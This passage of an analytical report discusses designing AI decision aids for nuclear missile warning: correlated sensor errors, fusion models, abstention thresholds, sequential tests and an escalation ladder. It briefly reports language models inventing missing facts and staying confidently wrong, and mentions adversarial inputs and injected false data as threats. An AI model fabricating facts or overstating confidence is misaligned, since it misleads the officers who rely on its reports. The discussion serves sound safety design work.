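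Agreement between command posts can be just as misleading. In Marsh's account, data from the large northern radars went only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other posts. If an officer at another post saw that the radars had confirmed an attack, he was seeing NORAD's conclusion, not a second source. In November 1979, too, displays at different posts matched even though the warning was false.

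An aid can also count the same reading twice. Under the 2011 instruction, messages travel by both a fast link and a slower one built to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy. If the deletion failed and an aid treated the copies as separate readings, it would raise a likelihood ratio of 950 to 902,500 without any new evidence. Marsh describes a related problem: a satellite and a radar place one launch at slightly different points, and the display shows two missiles.

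GAO reports that several companies are building the newest American low-orbit tracking satellites, and that each company supplies its own ground processing. The next step has less variety, because all of the tracks go to a unified system at each of two operations centers, which combines them. The three-dimensional track exists only after that step, so nobody can use it to check the software that made it.

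Retiring old equipment can remove variety too. The 2011 instruction lists the Defense Support Program satellites, a 1970s design, among its sources. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Although the old satellites were less capable than their successors, they were less likely to share a hidden flaw with them.

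Buying a second AI model to check the first may add less independence than the buyer expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or basic architecture, and when they were more accurate. Military buyers will naturally want the two most accurate models available, but those may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

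*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training data is one possible explanation, but part of the correlation must come from the questions, since any forecasters with the same public information will be surprised by many of the same events. Neither experiment tested missile detectors, which use very different data, but both are good reasons to measure whether two models fail together before counting them as two sources.

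Developers of missile-warning models may have to generate some of their training data artificially, as Tamburrini notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (2023). If they use one simulator to train both the satellite model and the radar model, any mistake in how it simulates an attack will affect how the aid interprets data from both sensors.

### One model reading every feed

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using AI to combine sensors, partly "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections" (quoted in Tamburrini). The statistical case for this is sound, because a fusion model can use readings just below a sensor's alarm threshold, which a rule that counts alarms discards. Two independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 300, might not trigger an alarm separately, but their combined likelihood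 ratio is 90,000.

The danger is that the same model now interprets both readings. Suppose an AI layer cuts the rate of each sensor's own false alarms from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Suppose also that the original shared fault remains, and that an unfamiliar kind of input makes the model misread both feeds as an attack once in 50,000 harmless events.

| False alarms per million harmless events | Before the AI layer | After |
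|---|---|---|
| Each sensor, tested alone | 1,010 | 130 |
| Both sensors together | 11 | 30 |

A test of either sensor alone would show that the AI had cut false alarms by almost 90 percent, but false alarms from both sensors at once, the kind most likely to persuade a president, would be nearly three times as common. These numbers are invented, and a good enough model would reduce both kinds of false alarm. There seems to be no public estimate of how often a real fusion model for missile warning misreads several feeds together, so a buyer would have to ask for that figure.

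A fusion model can also make the evidence from different sensors less independent, even when it is working correctly. If it learns that radar echoes usually follow satellite detections, it may classify a faint echo as a missile because the satellite has already reported one. This is sensible if the aid reports a single combined judgment, but misleading if the display lists "radar confirmation" as separate support, because the satellite's report is then counted twice. The software should therefore also score each sensor's data without using data from the others.

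A similar issue arises when one sensor cues another. GAO says that some of the new satellites search a wide area without prompting, while others have a narrower view and look where an operator or another sensor directs them. A cued sensor can still provide good evidence, since it may look and find nothing. But if the cue also lowers the threshold for reporting a detection, the sensor's confirmation is weaker evidence than a detection it would have made without the cue.

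### Missing and delayed sensors

The officers of June 1980 recognized that silence from a working sensor is evidence, and the aid can measure its strength the same way it measures an alarm's. In the example, a radar with a 95 percent hit rate stays silent in 5 percent of attacks and 99.9 percent of harmless events. Its silence therefore divides the odds of an attack by about 20, which lowers the combined likelihood ratio from 950 for the satellite alarm alone to about 48.

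If the radar is broken, its silence is not evidence, so the ratio stays at 950. If the crew doesn't know whether the radar is working and it has a 10 percent chance of being down, silence divides the odds by only about seven. The aid therefore needs data on the condition of each sensor, because a blank display doesn't show whether the radar is working.

The lack of a detection by a working radar is also uninformative until the missile could have come into range. A Russian ICBM takes at least ten minutes to do so in Blair's schedule, so "no radar detection" at minute four is not evidence of a false alarm. The aid should show when the radar ought to detect a missile on the reported path. If that time passes and a working radar still finds nothing, the lack of a detection is strong evidence against the alarm.

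Crews already report some of this. The 2011 instruction requires theater units to report any change in their status that will last more than two minutes, along with its cause and the expected time of repair. They rate themselves by the worst of three elements, the sensor, the processor and the communications link, so a perfect radar with a dead link does not count as working. But a two-minute threshold is too long for a strategic decision aid, because it would use up most of the time the warning teams have for their first report. An automatic signal every few seconds would work better, provided it tests the whole path from sensor to display.

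An unexplained outage is much weaker evidence of an attack than an alarm is, though NORAD was once prepared to treat one as a sign of attack in a crisis. If outages are twice as common during an attack as at other times, an outage has a likelihood ratio of two, compared with 950 for an alarm in the example.

When one kind of sensor is missing, a government can require stronger evidence from the other. Barrett and colleagues cite an account of Russian procedures in which radar data alone may support an attack signal, but with stricter criteria and somewhat longer tracking. Longer tracking averages out random noise and gives a better estimate of the object's path. It cannot correct an error that affects every reading from that radar, so repeated readings from one radar should not count as independent sources.

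### Deliberate deception

Even if sensors' accidental errors are independent, an enemy can try to cause several errors at once. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an overview from the Bavarian research institute bidt, lists false data inserted through a cyberattack as one of the dangers. A shared network or fusion model makes such an attack more attractive, because corrupting it could affect every source that depends on it.

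Tamburrini adds that neural networks can make mistakes no person would. In one experiment, small changes to images led a network to identify school buses as ostriches. Good performance on ordinary data is therefore not evidence that a model resists deception, though the experiment does not prove that anyone could deceive a missile-warning model so easily.

Using two sensors that rely on different physics makes deception harder, because a fake attack must look real on both. The aid still should not assume that a likelihood ratio calculated from accidental errors holds when an enemy may be causing the errors deliberately. If a cyberattack is plausible, the crew must be able to see how much of the evidence would remain if one link or one piece of software could not be trusted.

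### Rules for the design

The first safeguard is to show each sensor's own detections, with its condition and the time of its last reading, on a display that bypasses the fusion model. The display need not include unprocessed pixels, which few officers could interpret in three minutes. If an aid showed only its conclusion, staff with so little time could "only believe what the machine delivers", as bidt's overview puts it. The overview makes this claim about such staff in general, which is too pessimistic given what officers did in 1980.

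Every input also needs a record of its source, which the Pentagon's 2026 call for threat-analysis software already requires. A useful record would identify the sensor, the time of the measurement, any cue from another source, and each computer and model that handled the data. The aid could then detect when two reports came from the same reading. The record needs protection against tampering, and the display should summarize it in a few words, since nobody will read a long log during an alarm.

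Test data should carry a label from the moment a simulator or test site creates it. Under the 2011 instruction, crews preface spoken test reports with "exercise, exercise, exercise", and digital messages need an equivalent that later software cannot remove. A warning light or briefing, like those NORAD used in March 1980, depends on people remembering it. The system should keep data labeled as a test off the live warning display but still let the crew inspect it, because silently discarding it could let a faulty or forged label hide a real attack.

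At least one simple check should remain outside the AI system. In Marsh's account, NORAD's staff telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether they had detected the launch, and the 2011 instruction provides for sites to report by voice if the computers or data lines fail. A small program could also compare the number of missiles in the aid's assessment with the number in each sensor's own report. The check must use a different path from the aid, and crews must practice it often enough to finish in time. It should show any disagreement but not automatically cancel the alarm, because it would sometimes cancel a warning of a real attack.

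Finally, the aid should count reports as separate sources only if they are independent. Three command posts repeating NORAD's assessment count as one source, and so do two models that read the same satellite image. A satellite and a radar are closer to two, but if one fusion model interprets both, the display should mark that dependence. Engineers can map which sensors, links, computers and training data each report relies on, then estimate how often each shared part fails. They will have to update the map after every upgrade, since moving two feeds onto one processor can turn two sources into one without changing what the crew sees.

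## When the aid should withhold a judgment

Two good sensors can agree and still leave a lot of doubt. In the example with a shared fault, a double alarm on an ordinary day meant only a 5 percent chance of attack. An aid that can only raise an alarm or stay quiet cannot express that doubt. Designers can therefore add a third output, abstention, for when the evidence supports neither an alarm nor a dismissal. Machine-learning researchers call this the reject option.

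Abstaining takes up people's attention, and in a real attack it uses minutes they need for something else.

### The cost of abstaining

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstention in 1970, for the case in which both kinds of error are equally costly. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives a version for unequal costs. Let q be the posterior probability of attack, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of abstaining. The expected costs of the three outputs are:

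- **Staying quiet:** q × M
- **Raising an alarm:** (1 − q) × F
- **Abstaining:** R

Abstaining costs less than staying quiet when q is above R/M, and less than an alarm when q is below 1 − R/F. The aid should therefore abstain when:

**R/M < q < 1 − R/F**

A probability can satisfy both conditions only if R is less than MF/(M + F). If a miss (M) and a false alarm (F) each carry a loss of 100, R must be less than 50.

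| Cost of abstaining | Dismiss below | Abstain | Raise an alarm above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% to 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 40 | 40% | 40% to 60% | 60% |
| 50 or more | 50% | Never | 50% |

Time pressure raises R. Two minutes after a launch, an abstention does little harm because radar data are still to come. At minute 16 in Blair's schedule, the president has about a minute left, and an abstention is of little use to anyone. As R rises, the band in which the aid abstains narrows and finally disappears, leaving a single threshold, even though the evidence may be no better than before.

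Delay does the most harm when the attack is real, and Hu's general formula allows for this. Suppose that abstaining carries a loss of 40 during an attack and 5 otherwise, while each error still carries a loss of 100. The aid should then abstain when the probability of an attack is between about 8 and 70 percent, compared with 5 to 95 percent if the loss from abstaining were always 5. Most of the narrowing is at the top, so a dangerous delay is mainly a reason to raise the alarm at a lower probability.

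In a real warning system, a miss and a false alarm are unlikely to be equally bad. Suppose that the alarm only starts bomber engines, that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and that abstaining is a fifth as bad as a false alarm. The aid should then abstain when the probability of attack is between 0.02 and 80 percent. Under the earlier assumptions (a detector with a d' of 5, 1,500 events a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack), it would raise an alarm for about 27 percent of attacks, abstain for about 65 percent and dismiss the rest. It would also abstain on a harmless event about once every five years.

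On a quiet day, the aid would most likely respond to a real attack by abstaining. Only about one abstention in 300 would involve an attack, so a crew that treated "uncertain" as "probably nothing" would nearly always be right but would ignore most of the attacks that the aid had picked out.

All of this assumes that the aid's probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are never available in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors. But the rule doesn't need exact probabilities because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, it depends only on which side of each limit the probability falls.

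That helps when the base rate is unknown. In calm times, the alarm in the earlier table of base rates meant a 0.07, 0.7 or 6 percent chance of attack, depending on the assumed yearly risk. All three fall within the range for abstaining, 0.02 to 80 percent, so the aid should abstain whichever is right. In a crisis, the same alarm meant a 40, 87 or 98.5 percent chance. The aid should abstain at the lowest figure and raise an alarm at the other two, and it should tell the crew that its output depends on the assumption.

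### Waiting for another scan

Often the aid can wait for more data. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the mathematics of deciding when to stop collecting data grew out of a wartime complaint. The US Navy compared projectile designs by firing a fixed number of rounds, and Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer much earlier. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem of when to stop testing and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

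Wald's sequential test keeps a running total. After each scan, the software adds the natural logarithm of that scan's likelihood ratio, so that evidence for an attack raises the total and evidence against it lowers the total. It confirms the attack if the total reaches an upper bound, dismisses it at a lower bound, and otherwise takes another scan. If α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and β the highest acceptable miss rate, Wald's approximate bounds are:

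- **Confirm:** ln((1 − β) / α)
- **Dismiss:** ln(β / (1 − α))

For a false-alarm limit of one in a million and a miss limit of 1 percent, the bounds are about +13.8 and −4.6. If each scan moves the total by about 2 on average in the correct direction, the aid needs about seven scans to confirm an attack and about three to dismiss one. If the readings follow a bell curve, a test with a fixed number of scans would need 13 to meet the same limits. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

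Seven scans at ten-second intervals take 70 seconds, which fits within the three minutes warning teams have before their first report. At 30-second intervals they take three and a half minutes, which is too long. Some events will also take much longer than average.

The bounds also leave out the base rate. Reaching +13.8 means the evidence is about 990,000 times as probable in an attack as without one. On a quiet day, with the base rate used above, the chance of attack is then only about 40 percent.

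A more serious weakness is that the test treats each scan as independent, although repeated readings from one sensor can share an error. Suppose that one harmless event in 100,000 produces a lasting reflection that the satellite cannot distinguish from a plume. However many scans the satellite makes, the likelihood ratio they provide for an attack cannot exceed about 100,000, which corresponds to a total of 11.5. The aid should cap the satellite's contribution at that total and wait for readings from a different kind of sensor.

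### What a deadline changes

Wald's bounds stay fixed because his test can continue indefinitely. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu study the same choice when time may run out. Their model assigns a penalty of 1 to either kind of wrong answer, a small penalty to each further observation, and a separate penalty to missing the deadline. They prove that the range of probabilities in which waiting is worthwhile shrinks over time and eventually vanishes.

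The proof works backward from the deadline. At the deadline, no later reading can help, so the best policy is to choose the more probable explanation. One step earlier, waiting is worthwhile only if the next reading has a good enough chance of changing the answer. Further back, several readings remain, so waiting is worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities.

When the deadline is uncertain, the bounds move together earlier because time might run out at any step. An aid that shows a reliable countdown to each deadline could therefore let a crew wait longer for good evidence.

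This result supports accepting weaker evidence for the report the crew must make at minute four, but not for launching nuclear weapons as minute 17 approaches. The bounds meet at 50 percent only because both errors are equally bad in the model. If a mistaken launch were 1,000 times worse than failing to launch in time, the bounds would meet at about 99.9 percent, which is the threshold for deciding when abstaining isn't an option. A president who is 90 percent sure of an attack when time runs out should still not launch.

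The proof also assumes that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing by coin flip. Frazier and Yu note that if it is less bad, the range in which waiting is best may widen with time. The assumption may well be false for a launch decision, since a president who lets minute 17 pass can still retaliate with submarines.

### Three reasons to abstain

An aid may be unable to judge an event for several reasons, including evenly balanced evidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a model cannot reliably separate two kinds of event, from novelty, where an event is too different from anything in the training data. It lists broken sensors among the causes of novelty. The aid needs to report a suspected malfunction to the warning crew separately, because the remedy is different.

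| Reason | Example | What the aid should report | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced evidence | A faint plume that sunlight could also explain | The probability of attack, and which reading would settle the matter | Wait for that reading, or point another sensor at the launch site |
| Unfamiliar input | A new type of missile, or hundreds of launches at once | That it has no reliable probability, along with each sensor's own detections | Have an analyst examine the detections and check them against basic physics |
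| Suspected malfunction | Readings with impossible time stamps | Which part is suspect, and the assessment without it | Telephone the site and switch to a backup |

If the aid reports only "low confidence," operators can't tell whether the evidence is balanced, the object is unlike anything in the model's training data, or a sensor is broken. More scans may resolve balanced evidence, but they won't help much with an unfamiliar object. More scans from a broken sensor can make matters worse by repeating the same error.

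The aid must never ignore a warning just because it looks unfamiliar, since a massed attack would probably look unfamiliar too. It should check for malfunctions first, because a fault can also make readings look balanced or strange, but this check should not depend on how many missiles the sensor reports.

The structure of the software affects whether an aid can give a reason for withholding a judgment. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that screens each input before the predicting model sees it. This filter can catch unfamiliar data, and people can see why it withheld a prediction, but it usually cannot detect ambiguity because it has no access to the model's output. A filter placed after the model can use the model's confidence, but its reliability depends on how accurate that confidence is. In a third design, one model learns both to predict and to abstain. This can improve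 performance, but the two functions are then inseparable, which makes the design a poor choice for a crew that needs to know what to do next. A warning aid could use filters both before and after the model, as long as neither hides the original detections.

Researchers have only recently begun testing whether general-purpose models can tell these reasons apart. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that earlier tests sorted unanswerable questions by type. It instead examines whether the data or the model's own limits prevent a particular model from answering.

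### Calibration and selective classification

The rule for abstaining requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that events it rates as 70 percent likely to be missiles turn out to be missiles 70 percent of the time. Engineers can check calibration for missile detection but not for nuclear attack.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be calibrated by reporting the base rate for every input. A warning aid that gave every event a 0.00007 percent chance of attack might be perfectly calibrated, but it would never detect an attack.

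In selective classification, a model gives each case a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. Engineers measure the model's coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its accuracy on those cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. An ideal model that is right 80 percent of the time overall can answer 80 percent of cases without an error. At 90 percent coverage, its accuracy falls to about 89 percent because the additional answers are all wrong.

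Real models fall short of this partly because they give some wrong answers higher confidence scores than correct ones. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual ways of correcting confidence barely help, because they rescale the scores without changing their order. If a correction turns every 95 into an 80 and every 80 into a 60, the same cases remain at the bottom. Rescaling still matters for an aid with fixed limits, since it changes how many cases fall inside the band. But if a model scores a patch of sunlight above a real plume, rescaling won't reverse that order.

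A designer might also cap how often the aid can abstain, to protect the crew's time. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that minimizes the cost of errors while keeping abstentions below a set rate. In a warning system, a fixed cap would force the aid to guess most often during a crisis or a sensor failure, when unusual readings are most common.

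Overall accuracy is also a misleading target. Nearly every event is harmless, so an aid that dismissed everything would be almost perfectly accurate without ever abstaining. Engineers should measure how often an aid dismisses, flags or abstains, separately for real missiles and for harmless events.

### Conformal prediction and learning to defer

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set includes the truth. To build a 99 percent version, engineers take past events that have known causes and were not used to train the model, and use the model to score how poorly each event's true label fits. They then choose a cutoff so that about 99 percent of these scores are at or below it. For a new event, the aid reports every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

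If only one of the labels "missile" and "harmless" qualifies, that label is the aid's judgment. If both qualify, the evidence is too balanced for the aid to decide. If neither does, the event may be unlike anything in the earlier data. The method can work with almost any model, and ordinary launches provide enough data to use it for telling missiles from sunlight.

Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels for each event, is much less useful for attacks. Its guarantee is an average over all events, and attacks are so rare that a 99 percent version could leave "attack" out of every set and still meet its target. A separate 99 percent guarantee for attacks would need at least 99 examples of them; with fewer, the method would have to include "attack" in every set. There are no real examples, and if simulated attacks were used instead, the guarantee would cover only attacks that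 resemble the simulations.

In learning to defer, the software learns to hand over an event when the person who would handle it next is likely to do better, not just when its own confidence is low. If the model is right 70 percent of the time on some kind of event and analysts are right only 60 percent of the time, it should keep those events even when its confidence is low. It should hand over events that it gets right 90 percent of the time if analysts get them right 99 percent of the time.

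To learn when to withhold a judgment, the software needs records of people judging the same events it judges. Such records exist or could exist for routine tracks, but not for attacks. Developers must collect the records under realistic time limits, because analysts who took ten minutes over each case would appear more accurate than they would be with 30 seconds.

### How often current models abstain when they should

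Most of the recent tests involve general-purpose language models, which answer questions in text. These tests provide little evidence about how well software detects rocket plumes. But in 2026 the Pentagon requested warning software that reads intelligence reports, and such software will probably rely on language models.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered directly, because the questions had false premises, lacked essential facts or had no known answer. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning cut abstention by 24 percent on average, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. A carefully written instruction helped models abstain. These models are now old, but newer ones have related problems.

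*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice clinical questions with the correct answer removed and "insufficient information" offered as an option. GPT-4o chose that option in 38.2 percent of cases and the newer GPT-5 in only 19.2 percent. But GPT-5's average confidence was lower, at 69 percent compared with GPT-4o's 86 percent, so a system that withheld low-confidence answers might catch more of GPT-5's guesses.

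Stated confidence varies widely between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98 percent confidence on nearly all of its answers but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. None of the models abstained, though the test gave no credit for it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put nearly all of its answers either near 25 percent, which is chance with four options, or above 80 percent.

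Training can make a model considerably better at withholding wrong answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with a full reward for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and a partial reward for "I don't know". The most cautious setting gave 0.8 of the full reward for abstaining, so an abstention lost a fifth as much reward as an error. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, that setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 percent to 8.9 percent, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

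The model must have abstained on more than 70 percent of the problems to keep its error rate low. That was reasonable for a model that could solve at most about a fifth of them, but it also shows that an aid with a low error rate may leave most of the problems to people.

The usual training method was unreliable. In a maze with a hard-to-reach goal and an easy, safe exit, it produced software that always took the exit when the reward for doing so was 0.4, and almost never took it when the reward was 0.1. Once the software nearly always did one thing, it had too few examples of anything else to learn from. Arora and colleagues changed the objective so that rare successes kept a strong influence on training. Their method still requires training examples with known right answers, so it suits identifying missiles better than judging intent.

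### When conditions shift

A model's record on ordinary data may not hold when the data change. The test by Lehmann and colleagues is the closest to missile warning, since it used images from satellites and aircraft. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models and added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clean images to 34 percent under moderate cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest cloud.

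Almost every model remained overconfident when cloud covered the whole image. This was a greater failure than poor accuracy, which is understandable in those conditions. Withholding the least confident 10 percent of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to nothing as conditions worsened, because the models were confident in their wrong answers. The models trained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs.

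Standard corrections did little. Rescaling the confidence scores using clean images left the average calibration error of the satellite-trained models under moderate cloud at 0.40. A different type of classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. The corruptions were artificial and the task was to classify scenes on the ground, so the exact figures won't apply to a missile-warning satellite. But the results show why an aid should not rely on its own confidence to detect a change in conditions. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking at the model's internal activity for signs that an input is unusual. A warning aid could also use direct measurements, such as cloud cover and the sun's angle.

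Missing data can also leave an aid overconfident. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames from each video. A warning aid that received one satellite scan instead of three might also lower its confidence too little, so its software should limit the confidence it can report when scans are missing.

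Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee would not hold in an enemy attack with new weapons, because it assumes that new events come from the same conditions as the events used to set the cutoff. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee cannot hold under every change in conditions unless it assumes something about the change or lets the software abstain. The software can preserve the guarantee by refusing every input that looks too different, but in the worst case it may refuse nearly everything. The aid might then avoid errors during an attack only because it gave no answers.

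### The default at the deadline

If the aid abstains and nobody resolves the event in time, the forces stay as they are, just as if the aid had dismissed it. Abstaining is therefore a decision too, and officials need to choose in advance what will follow from it. They need to do this even if the aid passes the event to a person, because that person may be equally unsure or may not answer.

In the earlier bomber example, the aid raised an alarm for 27 percent of attacks and abstained for 65 percent. If unresolved abstentions count as dismissals, crews will start their engines in only about a quarter of attacks. If they count as alarms, crews will do so in about 91 percent, but will also start them unnecessarily about once every five years. Because starting the engines is reversible, the higher response rate is worth the occasional unnecessary start.

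A nuclear launch needs the opposite default because it is irreversible. The default, like the threshold, therefore has to vary by action.

| Action | Default if doubt remains | Main risk of this default |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the sensors again | Check | The crew has less time for other events |
| Starting bomber engines | Start | In a crisis, the other side may notice and go on alert |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Do not launch | A real attack may destroy the silo missiles |
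| Sounding a shelter alarm in a theater | Sound it | People stop responding if it happens too often |
| Firing a theater interceptor | Fire only if friendly aircraft cannot be in the area | A real missile may get through |

The case in the last row is the hardest because either mistake can kill people and there are only seconds to act. Commanders may reasonably choose one default for a crowded air corridor and another for airspace they have closed to their own aircraft.

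When the evidence is balanced, the aid can offer a best guess at the deadline by returning to the single threshold for that action. It should label the result a forced choice and keep showing the probability, so that nobody mistakes 55 percent for a firm finding. When the data are unfamiliar or a fault is suspected, the aid has no trustworthy probability to compare with the threshold. It should then leave out the doubtful source and, if the remaining evidence does not settle the matter, apply the default that officials chose beforehand.

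When data stop arriving, software can easily leave the last assessment on the screen by accident. This is a bad default because a "no threat" message from minute three could look current at minute eight. The display should show the age of each assessment and clear it when it expires.

The standard warning report has three levels of confidence in a threat: none, medium and high. It should also allow an abstention. "No confidence" could mean that working sensors have found nothing or that the crew cannot tell, and an officer deciding whether to keep bomber crews on alert needs to know which. A separate "cannot determine" report, with the reason and the time of the next useful reading, would distinguish the two.

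An enemy who learned the aid's defaults could try to exploit them. If doubt always led to dismissal, jamming a sensor would be an easy way to suppress a warning. If doubt always led to a visible alert, repeated jamming could exhaust the crews or provoke an alarm on the other side. Governments can vary the protective measures, but they should not change the rule against launching on unresolved doubt, and they could safely make that rule public.

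## Deciding who is told and what they may do

The aid sends people every alarm and every event on which it abstains. An escalation ladder sets in advance who is told at each level of warning, what they may do, and how the alert ends. Ending an alert needs as much care as starting one. In June 1980, bomber crews stayed on alert long after officers had rejected the data.

### A ladder with four levels

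The ladder below is an illustration. Its times are invented, but they fit Blair's schedule for an attack by Russian ICBMs.

| Level | Who learns of it, and how soon | What they see | What they may do | What cancels it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | Warning crew, within 5 seconds | Each sensor's readings and the aid's assessment | Recheck sensors, telephone the sites, point another sensor | The crew finds a harmless cause | After 90 seconds |
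| 2. Shared warning | Duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Command and the Pentagon, within 15 seconds | The same readings and the crew's doubts | Send bomber crews to their aircraft and start engines | NORAD's duty officer, after checking with the sensor sites | When the next sensor reading is due |
| 3. Senior conference | Defense secretary, senior commanders and the president's military aide, within a minute | A short summary, with the separate readings available | Prepare airborne command posts and get ready to move the president | NORAD's commander | Ten minutes after the next reading is due |
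| 4. President's conference | President, immediately | A spoken summary, the chance of attack under three base rates, and what is missing | Order any reversible measure; only the president may order a launch | NORAD's commander, with the president's agreement | Ten minutes after the predicted impact, if nothing has landed |

Level 1 opens when the aid raises an alarm or abstains. The crew opens Level 2 if it cannot explain the event within 90 seconds. The crew's first report is due at minute four. A report of "cannot determine" opens Level 3, and a report of medium or high confidence opens Level 4. If sensors show a massive attack, the crew goes directly to Level 4.

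Telling more people about a warning should not automatically trigger any measure. In 1980 an aircraft took off because a duty officer had widened a conference call to clear up confusion. Someone should have to order each measure separately, so that an officer can ask for senior help without moving any forces.

Raising an alert should be easier than canceling one. Any duty officer may raise an alert, since one worrying reading is reason enough to ask for help, but canceling it requires checking the readings from all the sensors.

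When an alert level expires, the responsible officer must renew the alert or close it. If nobody can reach that officer, the alert should stay at the same level and pass to a deputy, because an attack may have cut communications. Similarly, under the 2011 instruction quoted by Hayes, Strategic Command takes over the assessment if the responsible command cannot make one.

### The ladder on a clock

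Suppose that on an ordinary day one satellite reports five rocket plumes over a Russian missile field. This report is 950 times as likely during an attack as without one, the same ratio as for the single sensor's alarm in the earlier examples.

| Minutes after apparent launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The aid abstains and alerts the crew (Level 1) |
| 1:10 | The crew telephones the ground station and asks for a second satellite, which has no view |
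| 2:30 | The crew has no explanation and alerts the command posts (Level 2) |
| 2:45 | A voice poll begins; one post does not answer, so a second caller tries a direct line |
| 3:15 | Strategic Command's duty officer checks the satellite data and orders bomber engines started |
| 4:00 | The crew reports "cannot determine, radar due at minute 11"; NORAD opens Level 3 |
| 11:00 | The missiles should be in radar range; the radars find nothing |
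| 12:00 | Radar crews confirm by voice that their equipment is working; NORAD cancels the alert |
| 13:00 | Every post has acknowledged the cancellation; bomber crews stop their engines |

The bombers run their engines for about ten minutes, and the president's aide spends eight minutes on a call. A sensor like this one would produce about three false alarms every two years, but the crew should be able to explain many of them at Level 1.

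The last steps are different in a crisis. With the base rate 1,000 times higher, the chance of attack is still about 3 percent after the radars detect nothing. NORAD should then drop to Level 2 and keep the bombers ready until the predicted impact time has passed.

### What an alert should contain

Everyone on the ladder should work from the same alert, with more detail at the lower levels. At minute four in the example, the alert might read:

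| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Cannot determine |
| Chance of attack | 0.006%, 0.06% or 0.6%, for a low, middle or high base rate |
| Evidence for | Five heat sources over a known missile field |
| Evidence against | No sign of preparations at the field today |
| Sources | One satellite, last scan 8 seconds ago; all other reports repeat it |
| Missing | No second satellite in view; radar reading due at minute 11 |
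| Time left | 13 minutes until the silo missiles' launch deadline; at least 23 until impact |
| Measures in force | Bomber engines running |
| Sources not trusted | None |

The display should say that the option to fire the silo missiles before warheads land expires at minute 17, and list what remains afterwards, including the submarines. A countdown alone suggests that the president must act before it reaches zero.

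The alert contains no recommendation. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a long-running study of analysts at a computer security center, which advised giving them evidence instead of recommendations. The analysts used language models mainly to make sense of events and made the final judgment themselves. The study covers only one workplace, but its advice suits nuclear warning, where people could easily come to treat a recommendation as a decision as it moved up the chain of command.

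Theater warning follows a different practice, which strategic warning should not copy. The 2011 instruction tells the Missile Warning Center, which verifies theater reports, to give users a "worst case" scenario along with any information it knows to be false. The worst case helps soldiers decide whether to take shelter, but a president who heard only that would overestimate the chance of attack.

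The last field lets an officer mark a source as not trusted. The officers' checklists in June 1980 had no such step. The entry should record who made it, which source it concerns and the reason for it, and every command post should receive it immediately. The aid then recalculates its assessment without that source.

When an officer marks a source as distrusted, that should not cancel the alert, because distrust of a source is not evidence that there is no attack. But it should block any new measure that depends on that source alone. Another officer should review the decision within a minute or two, because a tired or frightened person could exclude the one sensor that is right.

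### Releasing, confirming and canceling a report

Theater crews follow up their automated reports by voice. Under the 2011 instruction, the crew opens a conference call and states whether there was one launch or several, and from which country. The crew or the Missile Warning Center then polls the participants one by one. If someone does not answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard", moves on, and normally tries to reach that person on another line. The center later summarizes the most accurate information and polls the main recipients again.

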